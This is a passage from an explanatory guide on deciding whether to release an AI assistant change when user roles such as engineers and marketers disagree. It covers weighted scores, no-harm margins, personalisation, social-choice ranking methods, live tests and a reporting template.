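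Errors in measuring a role affect the result more when that role has more weight. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the spread of opinion in a population from simulated groups. Equal weights gave better predictions overall than weights based on group size, partly because the predictions were worse for the groups with more weight. This is a reason to measure the largest role especially carefully, but it does not mean a product should serve a small role as much as a large one, because the finding is about prediction.

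Even with accurate weights, the majority's preference can decide every release. If engineers are 30% of users, each release in a series could make the product a little worse for them and still pass.

### A limit on harm to any role

To prevent this, a team can require that a release leave no role worse off by more than a set margin. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes a similar rule that Spotify uses when it tests changes on live users. The company releases a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and the test shows that every "guardrail" metric worsens by no more than a chosen margin. For a change meant to increase music listening, podcast listening might be a guardrail. Spotify also holds back a change if any metric gets significantly worse or if a check on the experiment itself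 fails.

A team could use the weighted net preference as its success metric and each role's net preference as a guardrail, with a margin of, say, 5 points. The net preference of Adobe's engineers, −3.0, seems to be within that margin. But the team would have to rule out a true average below −5, and with only two engineers the 95% lower limit is about −43.

Because a change must pass every guardrail, adding more guardrails makes a good change more likely to fail but does not increase the risk of releasing a harmful one. With one success test and two guardrails, each with 80% power, a good change passes all three only 51% of the time if the tests are independent. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable risk of missing a good change, here 20%, by the number of guardrails plus one. Each test then needs about 93.3% power.

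Under the earlier assumptions about how much raters vary, and with about 63 comparisons each, individual net preferences would have a standard deviation of about 16.1 points. In the formula below, 1.645 stands for a one-sided 0.05 threshold and 1.50 for 93.3% power:

raters per role = (1.645 + 1.50)² × 16.1² / 5² ≈ 103

A margin of 10 points would reduce this to 26. Both figures assume that the new system is no worse for the role, and they would be higher if it were slightly worse.

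Few teams can recruit 103 engineers. With a smaller sample, it is more honest to publish the margin of error and have a named person decide whether to accept the risk. Checking only whether the harm is statistically significant is not enough, because almost any system would pass that check with two engineers.

Even with plenty of raters, the rule can let a role that makes up 2% of users block a change that helps everyone else. It can also let through a series of small losses that add up to a large one, so the team should occasionally compare the current system with a much older version.

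### A different version for each role

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that if roles really want different things, they should not have to share a version. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. An engineer fixing live code also needs a different explanation from a student learning to program. Gârbacea argues that adapting to each user helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off.

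That is true only if the system identifies users correctly and the adaptation has no side effects. Suppose engineers are 30% of users, and Adobe gives them the baseline and everyone else the new system. Compared with giving everyone the new system, engineers gain 3.0 points, which raises the overall average by 0.9. But each marketer Adobe mistakes for an engineer loses 17.2 points. If Adobe misidentifies both roles at the same rate, an error rate of about 7% cancels the gain.

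Even a correct job title gives little information about an individual, as P1 and P2 show. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on the LaMP benchmark, but LaMP is built from text that users wrote themselves, such as reviews and emails, so these gains do not show that users would prefer suggestions chosen for their job.

Adapting to users can also limit what they discover. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without user profiles and records of past conversations. To check whether personalisation narrowed the advice, they paired 50 profiles with 100 open-ended questions, worked out which answers would be useful to each user, and identified which ones the models left out. Personal information worsened the models' results on this test by 41.7% on average. The profiles covered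 ten attributes, including health and profession, so a job title alone might do less harm. Still, an assistant that shows marketers only marketing features could hide other features they have yet to discover.

A simple way to adapt is to tell the model to answer as, say, a data engineer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares responses to the same tasks with and without an assigned role. The role improved qualities such as expert reasoning and organisation, but the model invented more details or followed instructions less well. A team that adapts its prompts this way should check accuracy again for each version.

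Separate versions are worth building when the difference between roles is large and the system can reliably recognise the role or task. Otherwise, a weighted score with a no-harm margin is a sensible default. The team can also let users choose a version, which avoids guessing their role, although many people never change a setting.

### What social choice theory adds

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, shows that no voting rule for three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea uses the theorem to argue that no way of averaging preferences is neutral, but acknowledges that its formal conditions do not transfer directly to model training. The theorem also does not apply to a choice between two systems, where majority voting satisfies all the conditions. A majority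 could still outvote engineers every time, and the theorem does not settle whether that is fair.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a single ranking of many models can fail a large minority of users. Suppose 60% of users rank six models from A to F and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley-Terry method used by Arena gives each model a single quality score and puts A, B and C on top. Users in the 40% who try the top three will find the three models they like least.

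Haghtalab and colleagues therefore want rankings to be "locally stable". In a shortlist of k models, no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one excluded model to everything on the list. A shortlist of A, B and C fails because 40% of users prefer F to all three, which is more than the limit of one third.

They prove that their method for choosing a shortlist stays within about 16 times this limit. For a shortlist of 16 or fewer, the proof guarantees nothing, because it allows 100% of users to be dissatisfied. The results were more encouraging in simulations with artificial users, which they created from Arena votes on 20 models, with preferences clustered by type of prompt. The Bradley-Terry ranking broke the limit for the top four and top five models in some simulations, but their own rankings never did.

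This method does not help a team choose between two systems. With a shortlist of one, the limit is 1/1, or 100% of users, so either system passes. The method would be more useful to a team that has ten prompts and wants to offer users three.

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a different method, the maximal lottery. It gives each model a probability of being chosen, such that the chosen model wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. It does not assume that one quality score can explain everyone's preferences. But it relies on pooled votes, so a small change in who votes can change the result, and the chosen model may do badly with some groups. Their "robust lottery" instead maximises the worst win rate over a range of possible mixes of groups.

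They tested it on 37,109 Arena votes, grouped by the prompt's language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided the probability among four models. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served group and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones.

Khalaf and colleagues also report that groups often reverse each other's preferences, but their clearest examples are based on few votes. For the pair of models with the most reversals, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, they had 54 comparisons in English, 17 in Polish, ten in Russian and five in Chinese. They also selected the most extreme pairs out of 253, so chance probably explains some of the reversals.

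With two systems, a maximal lottery simply picks the majority winner. A robust lottery mixes the two if the roles disagree. Using Adobe's net preferences of −3.0 and +17.2, and allowing any mix of roles, it would choose the new system with this probability:

17.2 / (17.2 + 3.0) ≈ 85%

Engineers would then be 2.6 points worse off than if everyone had the baseline, and marketers 2.6 points worse off than if everyone had the new system. Equalizing the losses like this is a poor way to run a product, because a random 15% of marketers would get the version they like less just to cut engineers' average loss from 3.0 points to 2.6. A team that knows users' roles can instead give each role the version it prefers.

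### When one criterion conflicts with another

Roles can agree about one criterion and disagree about another. When each rater counts equally, Adobe's engineers favour the new system on discoverability by 20 points and the product staff favour it by 19, so it wins on that criterion however the two roles are weighted. The difficulty is within the engineering role, because engineers rate the new system much better for discoverability but slightly worse for usefulness.

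A team could combine the two criteria into one score. The engineers' ratings would then favour the new system unless the team weighted usefulness more than about 6.6 times as heavily as discoverability (19.9 / 3.0). But a point on one criterion isn't necessarily worth the same as a point on the other, and how readily raters call ties affects the scores on both. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that designing a good combined metric usually takes long research and broad agreement within a company, and that the result can be hard to interpret.

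The release decision is usually clearer if a team chooses one criterion to improve and limits how much the other may worsen. Adobe wanted people to explore the platform, so it could require better discoverability and allow only a small loss of usefulness. A team whose users already know the product well might do the reverse. Either team should choose the criterion and the limit before seeing the results.

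Sometimes changing the design removes the conflict. Each set in the Adobe study typically had two suggestions, so one could cover the next step and the other an unfamiliar feature. The new system's question categories already allow for something like this. Shen and colleagues also propose tailoring the categories to how well a user knows the platform. New users could get more suggestions for discovery, and experienced users more for the task at hand.

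### When to run a live test

A live test is the best way to settle a disagreement about what customers will do, especially if the raters were colleagues standing in for them. It is suitable when both versions are safe to show, the team can easily undo the change, and users' behaviour reflects the criterion. Clicks can show whether engineers pick the new suggestions, but not whether the answers are accurate or whether people discover new features.

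The team should randomly assign users within each role and keep each user on the same version throughout. It also needs enough users in the smaller role. Suppose 10% of engineers click a suggestion during the test and the team wants to rule out a fall of more than one percentage point. Even with 80% power, it would need about 11,000 engineers on each version. A business product may not have that many engineers, in which case a live test might give a clear answer for marketers but not for engineers.

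Before the test, the team should write down which results would overrule the ratings. If engineers preferred the baseline but the test rules out a meaningful fall in clicks, the team can reasonably release the new system. If the test is too small to rule one out, the engineers' ratings are still the better evidence.

### A reporting template

Readers can check a release decision, or apply a different rule, only if the team publishes more than the pooled result.

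| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| Decision | What the team had to decide, the rule it chose in advance, and any role weights and no-harm margins |
| Criteria | The definitions, instructions and questions exactly as raters saw them, and which criterion was the main one |
| Raters | The number in each role, how the team recruited them, how well they knew the product, and whether they stood in for someone else |
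| Items | Where the inputs came from, how many each rater judged, and how many the roles had in common |
| Answers | Counts of every answer option and blank, for each rater and criterion; for example, "E2, engineer, usefulness: 13 new, 16 baseline, 2 equally good, 0 both bad, 1 blank" |
| Results by role | The average of the raters' net preferences, a margin of error based on the number of raters, and agreement within and between roles |
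| Sensitivity | Whether the winner changes with other role weights or without any one rater |
| Release | Which version each role received, and any live results by role |
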